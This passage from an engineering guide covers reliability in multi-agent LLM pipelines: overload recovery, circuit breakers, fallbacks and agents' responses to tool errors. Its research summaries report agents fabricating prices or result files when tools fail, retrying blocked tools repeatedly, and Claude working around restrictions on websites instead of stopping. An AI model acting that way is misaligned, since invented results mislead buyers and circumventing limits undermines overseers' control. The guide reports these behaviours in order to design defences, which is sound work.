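In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Huang and Liu (2026) found the same loop on vLLM, with a smaller model and one AMD processor that both read prompts and generated answers. They ran 12 pairs of 90-minute tests. Both tests in a pair had the same ordinary sessions, but one also received extra sessions for five minutes, which raised total arrivals to 2.5 times normal.

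In nine pairs, only the run with the burst failed persistently. Both runs failed in two pairs and neither failed in one. The two failures without a burst suggest that ordinary variation in arrivals can also trigger the loop. When the researchers turned off prefix caching and lowered the load to suit the slower server, a burst caused a backlog that eventually shrank. SGLang tolerated a short burst that made vLLM fail in some runs, but it failed after longer bursts.

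They also calculated when a failed server could recover without help. If every call misses the cache, one of their test sessions takes about 78 seconds of the server's time, so the server can finish 60 / 78 ≈ 0.77 sessions a minute. Sessions normally arrived at 2.1 a minute, so operators would have to turn away more than 60% of new sessions before the backlog could shrink. In tests, the break-even point was between 0.6 and 0.84 sessions a minute, which agrees with the calculation.

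#### Suspend sessions instead of only refusing new ones

Huang and Liu then tested ways to end the failure. They caused it with a four-minute burst and switched on a control six minutes after the burst ended. Some controls only held back new sessions, while others also suspended open sessions between calls, which they call parking. A parked session keeps its place and its conversation but makes no calls, so the server can discard its cached data and serve other sessions quickly.

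| Control | Failed runs that recovered | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | – |
| Hold back new sessions only | 2 of 8 | 21–23 minutes |
| Adjust the session limit by response time, with parking | 5 of 7 | 14–25 minutes |
| Fixed session limit, with parking | 7 of 7 | Up to 6 minutes |
| Memory budget, with parking | 7 of 7 | Under 5 minutes |

Holding back new sessions worked in one of the seven cases where the server had failed under every control, while both capacity-based limits with parking worked in all seven. Holding back new sessions still leaves dozens of open ones competing for the cache, and each has to finish its remaining calls at the slow rate.

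The memory budget adds up the context of all active sessions, including space for their next answers. It admits sessions while the total is below 75% of the server's cache memory and parks them when it exceeds 95%. Parked sessions resume before new ones start. Unlike a fixed limit, the budget doesn't require an estimate of a typical session. When the researchers switched from short sessions to long ones, fixed limits that suited the short sessions let the server fail, while tighter limits had caused unnecessary waits before the switch. The memory budget avoided both problems.

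Parking sessions cannot add capacity. With a larger model and realistic session lengths, the budget restored the cache, but sessions still arrived slightly faster than the server could finish them, so the queue kept growing. The operators would also have needed to shed load or add servers.

### How BASIN works

Lu and colleagues designed a scheduler called BASIN to keep the working set within the cache. It sits in front of the model server and combines four measures:

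- It predicts the largest context each session will reach, using the task description and the length of the first prompt.
- It admits a new session only if that session's predicted peak fits in the memory budget alongside those of all open sessions. It adjusts the budget according to how often prompts hit the cache.
- It stores cached prompts in idle memory on the processors that generate answers, and returns this memory when they need it.
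- It sheds waiting sessions if arrivals exceed the server's maximum rate over a long period.

BASIN also gives each session a fixed priority, which orders both the sessions waiting to start and the calls waiting inside the server:

priority = arrival time + predicted peak context / 30 tokens per second

The session with the lowest value goes first. This value is the session's arrival time plus about 22 minutes if its predicted peak is 40,000 tokens, or less than six minutes if its predicted peak is 10,000. The smaller session can therefore go first even if it arrives up to about 17 minutes after the larger one. New sessions of the smaller size that arrive later than this can't overtake the larger session, so they can't keep it waiting indefinitely.

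A simpler prototype, tested on four H200 processors, ordered sessions by arrival time and used their current context instead of a prediction. After arrivals rose to five times normal for 20 minutes, the prototype's goodput was 1.2–1.7 times that of Continuum, the best competing scheduler, and 2.4–3.6 times that of SGLang with only a larger cache. On a two-processor H100 system, where generating answers was the bottleneck, the prototype was barely better than Continuum (56.7 sessions an hour compared with 55.3).

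They tested the full version only in simulation, where its goodput was 1.2–2.05 times that of the best alternative in six surge scenarios. The simulator's goodput differed from real measurements by about 9% on average in the runs used to calibrate it, but by up to 32% in individual runs. The hardware results are therefore stronger evidence, though they cover fewer conditions.

### Finish open sessions or suspend them

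The two remedies differ mainly in that BASIN never suspends sessions that have already started, while Huang and Liu's memory budget does. BASIN avoids interrupting work, and it suits prevention because a well-chosen limit on new sessions keeps the working set from growing too large. But if an operator turns on that limit after the failure has begun, the pipeline has already admitted too many sessions.

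BASIN can still recover from that state because it also reorders calls inside the server. Low-priority calls wait while others finish, which works partly like parking. In simulation, switching BASIN on in a failed system restored goodput to 301 sessions an hour, compared with 109 without it. Clearing most of the backlog took another 103–128 minutes. With the entrance limit but no reordering inside the server, goodput during recovery fell to 36% of the full version's. This agrees with Huang and Liu's finding that controlling only new arrivals is not enough.

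These recovery times don't show which remedy is faster. Huang and Liu measured the time until the cache began working again, while Lu and colleagues measured the time until most of the backlog had cleared, after a much larger surge and on different hardware. Nobody has yet tested both remedies on the same failure.

Both studies also used independent sessions, but in the price pipeline, suspending a research agent would leave its orchestrator waiting while the orchestrator's conversation still took up memory. It is safer to admit or suspend a buyer's whole request, with room for the orchestrator and every agent it may start. Time spent suspended must also count towards the request's deadline. In Huang and Liu's recovery tests, sessions under the memory budget took a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 3.8 on a server that had never failed. A delay that long would exceed the seven minutes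 allowed for research, so the pipeline should refuse new requests it cannot finish in time instead of leaving them in a queue.

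## Use circuit breakers and fallbacks

Limits on incoming work keep a healthy component from becoming overloaded. They don't help once the component has failed, because research agents keep sending searches that each wait ten seconds and return nothing. A circuit breaker stops these calls, and a fallback gives the pipeline an alternative.

### How a breaker opens and closes

*Method Overloading the Circuit* (Meiklejohn, Stark and colleagues, 2022) describes three circuit breaker states: closed, open and half-open. A closed breaker lets calls through while counting errors, and sometimes slow responses, over a recent period. If they exceed a threshold, the breaker opens and immediately returns an error for each call instead of letting it through. After a cooldown, the breaker becomes half-open and lets test calls through. If a test call fails, it opens again.

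Suppose the price pipeline's gateway has one breaker for the search tool. The breaker opens when at least 20 searches have finished in the last 30 seconds and at least half of them failed. After a 30-second cooldown, it allows five test searches and closes only if all five succeed. The pipeline sends 200 searches a minute, and the tool stops answering for 70 seconds. The table leaves out retries.

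| Time | State | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Closed | The tool stops answering |
| 0:10 | Closed | The first searches time out |
| 0:20 | Open | About 33 of the last 67 results are failures |
| 0:50 | Half-open | Five test searches go out |
| 1:00 | Open | The tests time out |
| 1:10 | Open | The tool recovers |
| 1:30 | Half-open | Five more test searches go out |
| 1:31 | Closed | The tests succeed |

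With the breaker, about 70 searches reach the tool during the outage, compared with about 230 without it. The others fail immediately, which leaves the agents time to try something else. But the breaker also blocks about 65 searches after the tool has recovered. A shorter cooldown would reduce that number but send more tests to a tool that is still down. Microsoft suggests starting with a cooldown of a few seconds and lengthening it to a few minutes if the failure continues.

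Circuit breaker settings are hard to choose. Shopify's engineers severely underestimated the difficulty when they introduced breakers in 2014, according to Napkin Math, and teams often don't learn that the defaults are inadequate until their next outage.

### Decide what counts as a failure

Fowler points out in *Circuit Breaker* that some errors are a normal part of the work and should not open a breaker. At the delivery company DoorDash, a bot sent malformed requests, which an internal service correctly rejected. Another service turned the rejections into general server errors, and a breaker counted them and opened, blocking everyone else's requests.

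An agent can cause the same problem by writing malformed tool calls. Iannillo and colleagues found that agents treated every failure as temporary and retried with small changes, so one agent can produce many errors. The breaker should ignore cancellations and errors caused by the request itself. Another DoorDash breaker opened against a service that had received no calls, because the calling program had cancelled its remaining calls after a different service failed.

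Failures are harder to handle when a tool call succeeds but returns useless content. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) ran five agents through 120 scenarios with faulty tools. Most failures came from agents confidently using incorrect tool output. Retries raised the weakest agent's success on timeout errors from as low as 30% to 100%, but it handled only three or four in ten stale-data cases with any remedy tested. A circuit breaker that counts errors and timeouts would miss stale data too, because the calls succeed.

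The harness can check the content of results and report bad ones to the breaker, but a simple check in code is safer than a model's opinion. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two model judges agreed only moderately when they classified agents' behaviour (κ = 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but much more closely when they compared answers with known correct ones (κ = 0.91).

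For the search tool, the team could regularly run a search with a known answer and count an empty or outdated result as a failure. An empty result from an ordinary search is ambiguous, because the supplier may not publish a price. But if the share of empty results rises from a normal 5% to 60%, the tool has probably failed.

### Choose what each breaker covers

A circuit breaker that covers too many requests can itself cause an outage. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe an outage at the audiobook company Audible, where the metadata for a popular book was missing and repeated requests for the book used up the service's capacity. A breaker for that one book could have stopped the retries, but one for all audiobook requests would have shut down the service.

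Agent pipelines have several possible scopes.

| One breaker for each | What it catches | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool operation | A fault in search while the tool's other functions work | Rarely used operations give it few results to judge from |
| Model at one provider | Overload of that model | It may open when only some of the model's servers fail |
| Provider account | An expired key or a used-up quota | One model's errors can block the others |
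| Agent | A fault in that agent's setup | Every agent has to discover a shared outage for itself |
| Task | A task that fails wherever it runs | Other tasks keep calling the failing component |

A separate breaker for each agent would be nearly useless for the search tool, because each research agent sends its five searches in parallel and all five have gone out before the first one times out. Five results are also too few to estimate the failure rate well. If 20% of searches fail at random, at least three of the five will fail for about 6% of agents, which would open their breakers at a 50% threshold. A breaker in the shared gateway would base its estimate on far more results.

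### Test recovery when a trial is slow and expensive

A test search takes a second, but a test research session normally takes two minutes. If the model server is still failing, the session may run for the full seven minutes, and every model call it makes costs money.

Some breakers use a health check, a small request that tests whether the component is working. The check uses few resources, but it can succeed while real work fails. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues five failures in gateways that connect applications to several model providers. The most severe ones returned a success code and passed every standard health check. A short test prompt can also succeed on a server that is too slow for a long conversation.

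A lightweight check can show that a component is still down, but passing it should not be enough to close the breaker. After the check passes, the gateway could admit one research session that a buyer has already requested, so that a successful test also produces useful work. If the session's first few model calls go well, the gateway could admit more sessions in steps. Any test must also be safe to repeat, which rules out payments and emails. This procedure is based on engineering judgment and has not been tested in a controlled comparison.

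Salesforce, which sells an agent platform, uses a circuit breaker with a long cooldown. According to its *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up*, if at least 40% of its OpenAI traffic fails within 60 seconds, its gateway sends all OpenAI traffic to the same model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The breaker resets after 20 minutes if OpenAI has recovered, which avoids switching back and forth during a partial recovery.

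### How a breaker can make a partial failure complete

The main criticism of circuit breakers is that large systems often fail only in part. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, gives the example of a database that splits names into three parts, A–H, I–R and S–Z. If the A–H part is overloaded, opening the breaker also blocks requests for Jane and Tracy, whose data is still available. Leaving it closed doesn't reduce the load on the overloaded part.

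Model providers fail this way too. In January 2026, a configuration error at Anthropic sent too much traffic to some Claude Opus 4.5 servers, raising error rates for about two hours over two incidents, according to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026).

Suppose such a fault makes a third of calls fail, depending on which server receives them. A breaker with a 30% threshold opens and raises the failure rate to 100%, while one with a 50% threshold never opens. A single retry to a randomly chosen server would lower the failure rate to about 11%, as long as the healthy servers can handle a third more attempts.

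#### Narrow the scope

One reply is to use narrower breakers. The price pipeline could have one for each supplier's website, so that one site blocking the search tool does not stop searches of the others. But if the 200 searches a minute cover 40 suppliers, each breaker gets only five results a minute and takes four minutes to collect 20. Brooker's objection still applies to model providers, because callers cannot see which server will handle a call. Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed breakers that take account of a call's path and selected arguments, but had not yet built them.

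#### Stop only the retries

A circuit breaker can also let first attempts through and block only retries. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, simulated this with 100 clients. The clients got most of the benefit of retrying at low failure rates and added no extra load above the breaker's failure threshold. However, each client estimated the failure rate from only its own few calls, so the breakers opened at about half the expected rate.

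With more and smaller clients, the breakers opened even earlier. A token bucket, the kind of retry budget described above, instead allowed too many retries. Sharing one count between clients would change these results, which is easy to do in a pipeline with a gateway. The simulation used random failures and did not model overload, so it cannot show which method ends a retry storm sooner.

#### Throttle gradually

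Adaptive throttling avoids the sudden switch between all calls and none. In the version in Google's *Handling Overload*, each client refuses a call itself with probability

max(0, (requests − 2 × accepts) / (requests + 1))

Here, "requests" is the number of calls the client wanted to make in the last two minutes, and "accepts" is the number the server accepted. The price pipeline attempts 400 searches in two minutes. If the tool accepts two-thirds of them, the result is zero and the client sends every search. If the tool can accept only 40, the client refuses about 80% of the searches and sends the remaining 80 or so. These calls also continuously test whether the tool has recovered.

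### Where the evidence is thin

Meiklejohn and colleagues note that circuit breakers have received little academic study even in ordinary web services. Their use in agent systems is even less well supported by evidence. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent framework that includes breakers and bulkheads, but presents them as supporting infrastructure, separate from the contributions it evaluates.

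*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) injected faults into 100 tasks and compared ways to recover. With one recovery attempt per task, matching the action to the failure led to 94.0% success, compared with 85.3% for retries alone. This supports having several responses available, including a substitute tool or a reduced result, but the study did not test a circuit breaker. Salesforce says its design gives 99.99% availability, but it does not publish a comparison that separates the breaker's effect from the backup model's.

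The case for breakers in agent pipelines is therefore based mainly on experience with other services. The thresholds in the search example are starting points that a team would have to test on its own traffic.

### Choose a fallback

Waiting for a provider to recover is rarely enough. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) collected outage reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and counted disruptions that lasted between one hour and one day.

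| Provider | Disruptions | Total hours | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 303 | 838 | 2.8 hours |
| OpenAI | 175 | 887 | 5.1 hours |
| Google | 37 | 218 | 5.9 hours |

The figures show that an outage can easily outlast the price pipeline's 15-minute deadline. They can't be used to rank the providers' reliability, because companies differ in what they report and many incidents affect only some users. The pipeline has four kinds of fallback.

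| Fallback | In the price pipeline | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | Research continues at a different provider | Spare quota, and prompts that suit the new model |
| Cached answer | Last week's price, with its date | The price may have changed |
| Reduced result | A ranking of three suppliers that names the missing one | Too few suppliers may remain |
| A person | An employee calls the supplier | At five minutes per request, one person can handle 12 of the 600 requests an hour |

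A circuit breaker can return a cached answer or default value by itself, but the harness should label it as such. Otherwise, an agent may treat an old price as current.

A backup model needs the full conversation history. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) switched providers 750 times just as a user asked about an earlier detail. The backup answered correctly in 744 cases when it received the full history and in none when it received only the last message. The researchers work for a gateway company and designed the weaker version to discard the history, so the size of the gap means little. However, the backup still returned normal responses without the history, so a circuit breaker would have counted them as successes.

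### Check that the backup can take the load

Switching all traffic to a backup can overload it. The price pipeline makes 250 model calls a minute, 25 for each of its ten requests. Suppose the backup account allows 150 calls a minute and another pipeline already uses 50. After the switch, the account receives 300 calls a minute and rejects half of them, including some from the other pipeline, which had been working normally.

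The 100 spare calls are enough for only four requests a minute, so the gateway should lower the pipeline's admission limit from ten to four when it switches to the backup, and offer the remaining buyers a cached answer or a later one. The backup also starts without cached prompts, so it must process the whole conversation on each open session's first call. The same problem can occur when traffic returns to the original provider, so the gateway should move sessions back in steps.

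Pandey and Singh caused this kind of overload by accident in *ContinuityBench*. They moved 100 simultaneous conversations to a Gemini account limited to 15 requests a minute, and the clients retried every two seconds, which can produce 3,000 attempts a minute. The account stayed locked out, and the proxy eventually crashed. Pandey and Singh say backoff with jitter solved the problem, but their final tests used a different backup. Even with perfect timing, 100 requests would take almost seven minutes at 15 a minute.

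Routing can also overload part of a provider's own system. In July 2026, a configuration change concentrated ChatGPT's web traffic on a smaller part of the available capacity and caused about 40 minutes of errors, according to OpenAI (2026).

Salesforce's gateway also sends a second, parallel call when the first is slow, and uses whichever answer arrives first. This helps with an occasional delay, but if overload slows every call, it can double the load. The pipeline should count these extra calls against its retry budget.

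### Look for dependencies that the backup shares

Agents that use the same model provider fail together when it goes down. Suppose each provider is unavailable 5% of the time. If the four research agents share one provider, they all fail 5% of the time. With four independent providers, all four fail at once only about 0.0006% of the time. However, sharing makes it more likely that all four work (95% compared with 81%), so separate providers help only if the pipeline can use a partial result.

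Two products can also share a dependency that users cannot see. On July 23, 2026, failed network maintenance at one infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its coding tool Codex, according to OpenAI (2026). After the initial recovery, the provider's automatic protection against attacks caused a second disruption. A backup that used another OpenAI product could have failed at the same time.

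AI services from different companies can also fail at the same time. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) calculated from the companies' incident records that outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped for 93 minutes on September 3, 2026. OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem and SpaceXAI an outage at its Memphis data centre. SpaceXAI also apologised to companies that use its computing capacity, but Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that public information did not confirm a common cause.

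Some overlap is likely even if the outages were independent. Wu's totals correspond to at most 5.7% of the 22-month period for OpenAI and 5.4% for Anthropic, so independent outages would have overlapped for up to about 48 hours.

The pipeline map should therefore list each backup's model, provider, cloud and network. Salesforce's backup protects against a failure of OpenAI's servers, but not against a defect in the model. The price pipeline should also keep at least one fallback that doesn't depend on a model provider, such as a table of recent prices that a buyer can open directly.

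## Decide how agents respond to errors

An agent that receives an error can use a fallback that someone chose in advance, such as a backup provider or a cached price, but it can also improvise. Improvisation is the main reason to expect agent pipelines to fail in ways that ordinary services do not.

### Compare the possible responses

Suppose the search tool rejects every request, and the harness notifies a research agent that its five searches have failed. The table shows what can happen next.

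| Response | Effect on load | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the searches | Amplifies: five more searches reach the failing tool | No benefit while the tool is down |
| Switch tools | Moves the load, for example to a supplier directory | Good if the directory is current and has spare capacity |
| Delegate the task again | Amplifies most: a whole new session starts, with its own model calls | No benefit while the tool is down |
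| Change the plan | Damps or amplifies, depending on how many calls the new plan needs | Often a partial result |
| Give up and report it | Damps | One supplier is missing, and the buyer knows it |
| Answer without evidence | Damps | Amplifies: an invented price can reach the buyer |

If every research agent in the price pipeline rewords its five searches once, the load on the search tool rises from 200 searches a minute to 400, its full capacity. If the agents make up prices instead, the load stays at 200 and each session ends with a normal-looking answer. The invented prices harm buyers more than the extra searches do, but they would look like the milder problem on a dashboard.

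Iannillo and colleagues recorded several of these responses. In one run, all three tools of a car-price service denied access. The model noted that it might lack permission and could stop, but it kept retrying with slightly different parameters until it ran out of turns. In another run, an agent never got an answer from the tool it was supposed to use, so it wrote a detailed comparison of two programming interfaces from memory. A third agent told the user that it could not reach a map tool and offered to try a different approach, but it scored zero because it had not completed the task.

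### A larger model did not tolerate faults better

These runs come from an experiment with 25 tasks, two open models (gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b) and three agent frameworks. Iannillo and colleagues used a program that sat between the agents and their tools and injected errors, delays or corrupted values, or left calls unanswered. They matched the mix of faults to their collection of public MCP failure reports, so about 71% were explicit error messages. The experiment had 1,350 runs, including those in two fault-free conditions used for comparison.

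Faults reduced the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller model did. It finished fewer of its runs under faults (91.1% compared with 95.6%), though that difference could be chance. When it finished, its answers scored slightly higher than the smaller model's.

The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is broader than this evidence supports. The two models come from one family, neither is close to the leading models of late 2026, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a modest advantage for either. The experiment also provides little evidence about brief faults, because almost none of the injected faults were brief.

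The framework had a clearer effect on what agents did next. The table shows their immediate response to 1,302 faulty tool calls.

| Framework | Called another tool | Called the same tool | Made no more calls | Average tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench planner | 68% | 21% | 11% | 8.3 |
| LangChain | 33% | 24% | 44% | 2.5 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 18% | 49% | 1.9 |

The MCP-Bench program prompts the model for a new list of tool calls in every round, which encourages it to try another tool. The other two frameworks stop as soon as the model writes an answer without a tool call. LangChain agents lost the fewest points, but the margin was narrow, and the MCP-Bench agents encountered more faults because they made more calls.

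Faults did not detectably change the number of tool calls per run in any of the frameworks, so on average agents redirected their calls instead of making more. For a shared tool, the exceptions matter more than the average. In 38 of the 450 runs with fault injection, the agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and the longest series was 12 retries.

Answers without evidence were less common, and faults were not their main cause. A model judge found plausible answers with almost no proper tool use in 27 of the 450 runs with fault injection and in 21 of the 450 runs through the same program without faults. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. A team that watches for such answers only during outages would miss many of them.

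### The same error can lead to different actions

An error message normally reaches the model as the result of its tool call. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested whether the message's position in the conversation matters in *Same Error, Different Recovery*. They gave 13 open models the same errors in several forms, with or without one sentence of guidance. For a permission error, the guidance began "This cannot be fixed by retrying or by changing the arguments".

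When a temporary error stayed in the tool result without guidance, five of the six models in the first test repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, even though repeating it was the right response. The agents in the tool-fault experiment made the opposite mistake and kept trying tools that could not recover. A model's own judgement about whether to retry is therefore unreliable.

Moving the error into a separate note made those five models choose correctly almost every time. But the version that worked best in this first test also deleted the failed call from the conversation, which caused a serious problem in Llama models. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of permanent errors when it received them in the usual way, but after only 2% when the failed call was deleted. Keeping the failed call and adding the note after it as a new message made the model stop after 100% of permanent errors.

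With the failed call deleted, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B called a tool again in all 60 cases, despite the stronger instruction "Do not call any tool again." Adding a new message after the failed call made it stop in 59 of 60 cases.

Woo and colleagues then built this form into a model server, which had to recognise and classify errors by itself. In one test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. Two models each attempted six tasks.

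| Measure | Qwen3-8B, usual errors | Qwen3-32B, usual errors | Both models, with the added note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reported the access problem | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| Average requests to the service | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Runs that wrote a made-up result file | 33% | 50% | 0% |

A clear note reduced both the repeated requests and the fabricated results. However, there were only twelve runs, and the note did not help in every case. When the service failed only temporarily, the note helped Qwen3-32B but not Qwen3-8B. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with faulty tools, it raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark.

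The server's main weakness was in classifying errors. It gave correct guidance for only 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors and none for most of the rest. A client that received the exact type of each fault did another 17 to 19 points better, even though it put its guidance in the ordinary tool result. This suggests that the harness, which often has the error code, should label the error so the model or server doesn't have to infer its type from the text.

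### More recovery steps can mean more timeouts

Developers may respond to these problems by adding more ways to recover. *ChromaFlow* (Mittal, 2026) compared a baseline agent with a version that had more planning and recovery steps. Both attempted 53 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions often require search and work with files.

| Measure | Baseline | With added recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29 | 27 |
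| Mentions of timeouts in the logs | 769 | 939 |
| Mentions of tool failures | 170 | 282 |
| Error traces from the code | 62 | 141 |
| Estimated cost | $197 | $232 |

Mittal attributes part of the problem to retrying operations that would keep failing, such as reading a missing file or calling an unavailable provider. Each retry took time without giving the model new information, and accumulated timeouts could push the agent to answer before it had checked its evidence.

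The drop in accuracy is too small to mean much. Six answers changed from correct to wrong and four from wrong to correct, and each version ran only once, with a different random seed. Mittal also changed several things at once, and one timeout can appear many times in a log. The comparison is better evidence that recovery steps can add work without any visible benefit.

A later version answered 30 questions correctly, one more than the baseline, but that difference could also be due to chance. This version used a single search provider, which had to pass a health check before the run, and allowed no changes to the agent during the run. Mittal recommends limiting retries for each task and tool, and requiring a reason for any extra planning.

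### Copies of one model can all choose the same alternative

Jitter only spreads retries over time, so agents that all switch to the same fallback tool can still overload it. Suppose the search tool fails and every research agent switches to a supplier directory that can handle 60 lookups a minute. If together they send 200 a minute, random waits of a few seconds will not lower that rate. The harness may not add a wait at all, because a call to a new tool looks like a first attempt.

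Experiments on agents that compete for limited capacity show that this can happen. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Luna one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A could complete six jobs in each round and server B two. The agents chose at the same time, and each could see how many requests the servers had received, completed and rejected in the previous round. All 12 groups behaved identically:

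1. All 16 agents chose A, which completed six jobs and rejected ten.
2. All ten rejected agents switched to B, which completed two, while A stood idle.
3. All eight remaining agents returned to A, which completed six.

The last two agents finished in the fourth round. Each group made 36 attempts for 16 jobs, an amplification factor of 2.25. With an ideal split, 24 attempts over two rounds would have been enough. When the researchers hid the request counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the groups needed only about 29 attempts each. Seeing the counts made the agents' choices worse because they all reacted in the same way.

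In another test, nine agents had one round left and saw evidence that server A had recovered from an outage. The servers could complete eight jobs together. Four of the five models sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9. If each agent had picked a server at random, using the best possible odds, they would have averaged 7.4. In a related test with two of the models, telling the agents how many others were competing did not solve the problem.

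#### Why a prompt may not separate them

Giving each agent a different random number, without instructions, raised the average to about 7.4 jobs for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini, but GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 still crowded onto A. Giving all nine agents the same number did not work for Sol, so the benefit came from the differences between agents. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) found random numbers even less dependable. In a small repeated game that rewarded the less popular choice, the numbers made copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro less alike at two of three group sizes but did not improve their results relative to a weaker model.

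Warning agents about crowding can also make it worse. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini repeatedly chose between two roads, and a daily tip named the one that had been less crowded. When the researchers added a warning that many others might follow the tip, nearly all the agents stayed on the crowded road, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Human groups stayed close to an even split. An error message that warns every agent about a busy backup could have a similar effect.

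Using several models may not make agents choose differently either. *BiasBusters* (2025) offered models a choice of equivalent programming interfaces and found that GPT-4.1 mini, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and a large Qwen model tended to favour the same ones. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's wording more random, is also a weak remedy. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) found that randomly changing the agent's final decision kept choices more varied than raising the temperature did.

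Agents can also fail to act at all. In *Worse Together* (2026), teams of 4 to 16 agents had to prioritise jobs under a shared token budget too small for all of them. In larger teams without a leader, fewer agents did anything about the shortage. Adding a lead agent to direct the others helped, except in the largest teams.

These are simulations and games, and the server experiment had no queue or duplicate work. They therefore show that agents can overload an alternative together, but not that the overload can sustain a metastable failure.

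#### Assign the alternatives

It is safer for the gateway to choose each agent's fallback. Suppose a second search provider can take 100 searches a minute and the supplier directory 60. The gateway could send 100 of the pipeline's 200 searches to the provider and 60 to the directory, and answer the remaining 40 with saved prices. Assigning searches at random in the same proportions would be simpler but would sometimes exceed a limit, which the gateway can avoid by counting the searches it has already sent to each service.

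### Is ordinary service engineering enough?

Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents competing for a model provider are like programs competing for a processor, so established scheduling methods apply. They conclude that starting their 11 coding agents five seconds apart would have prevented the three failures, which they attribute to poor coordination rather than a lack of capacity. Their proxy hides errors from the agents, so a model cannot react badly to those errors.

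This argument is convincing for brief faults. It also holds for load in general, because a gateway can still count and refuse reworded searches and repeated delegations. However, the simulated agents in the tests could not switch tools or invent an answer, so the tests could not show the problems those choices cause.

The argument fails for permanent errors. Hidden retries cannot supply a missing permission, so the model eventually has to learn about the error and respond. Rate limits and circuit breakers can then keep the response from overloading a tool, but they cannot ensure that the response is sensible. Teams need the ordinary controls first, and then rules for what the agent may do after those controls stop a call.

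### Choose what the harness handles and what the model decides

The harness should silently handle errors that it can resolve within the task's deadline and retry budget, and pass errors that require a decision to the model.

| Error | What the harness does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Lost connection or short rate limit | Waits and retries if the action is safe to repeat | Only the result, if a retry succeeds |
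| Invalid argument | Does not retry | The value to correct |
| Missing permission or missing tool | Blocks further calls to that tool | The cause and the permitted alternatives |
| Long outage or shortage | Stops retrying and informs the orchestrator's harness | The cause, the waiting time and the assigned fallback |
| Timeout of a payment or email | Checks whether the action happened | The outcome, or a statement that it is unknown |

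#### Write errors that support a decision

A useful error message gives the cause, whether and when to retry, and what else the agent may do. In the price pipeline, a research agent could receive this:

> The search tool is overloaded and the harness has already retried. Do not search again, in any wording, before 14:05. You may use last week's saved price if you include its date, or return "price not found". You have three minutes and two searches left.

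The results from Woo and colleagues support keeping the failed call in the conversation and placing such a note after it. The best position varied between models, so the team should test different positions on the model it uses. If the harness cannot classify an error, it should pass on the original text without advice, because calling a permanent error temporary encourages useless retries.

The last sentence of the message shows the agent its call budget, which helps it plan. It should describe that agent's own allowance rather than the state of a shared tool, because seeing the tool's state could make all the agents react at once. None of these experiments tested whether agents use a visible call budget well.

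#### Enforce the limits outside the prompt

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A limit stated only in the prompt works only if the model follows it. The harness should therefore itself block the forbidden call, even if the call is reworded or comes from a newly delegated agent. If an agent has a general tool such as a command line, the limit also has to cover network access, or the agent can use that tool to reach the blocked service.

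An agent that made 12 retries in a row would use more than half of the price pipeline's budget of 20 retries a minute. Simple stopping rules could prevent this. The harness could limit each agent to two extra searches and block the tool immediately after a permanent error. The overall turn limit would still apply, because an agent can also loop between several working tools.

An agent that reaches a limit needs an acceptable way to finish. The research agents' output format should allow "price not found" with a reason, and the orchestrator should accept this as a completed task. If the orchestrator treats every missing price as a failure and delegates the task again, an agent that honestly reports a missing price creates more load than one that invents a number.

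## Stop wrong results from spreading between agents

Timeouts, retries and circuit breakers cannot stop a wrong result that raises no error. Teams need other safeguards for that, but these add work that can itself overload the pipeline.

### How one wrong price reaches the buyer

Suppose the misread price is $40 per hundred units, which a research agent takes for $40 per unit. The error can spread in four steps:

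1. The research agent reports "$40 per unit", which is a plausible price for many parts.
2. The ranking agent receives the figure without the supplier's page, treats it as given and puts the supplier last.
3. The orchestrator's summary, the ranking and the notes for the writing agent all repeat the figure. The writing agent sees three mentions that look like confirmation, although they all come from one misreading.
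4. The writing agent advises against the supplier, and no error signal marks the recommendation as wrong.

A crash would have done less harm, because the orchestrator would have continued at the deadline with three prices and the recommendation would have named the missing supplier.

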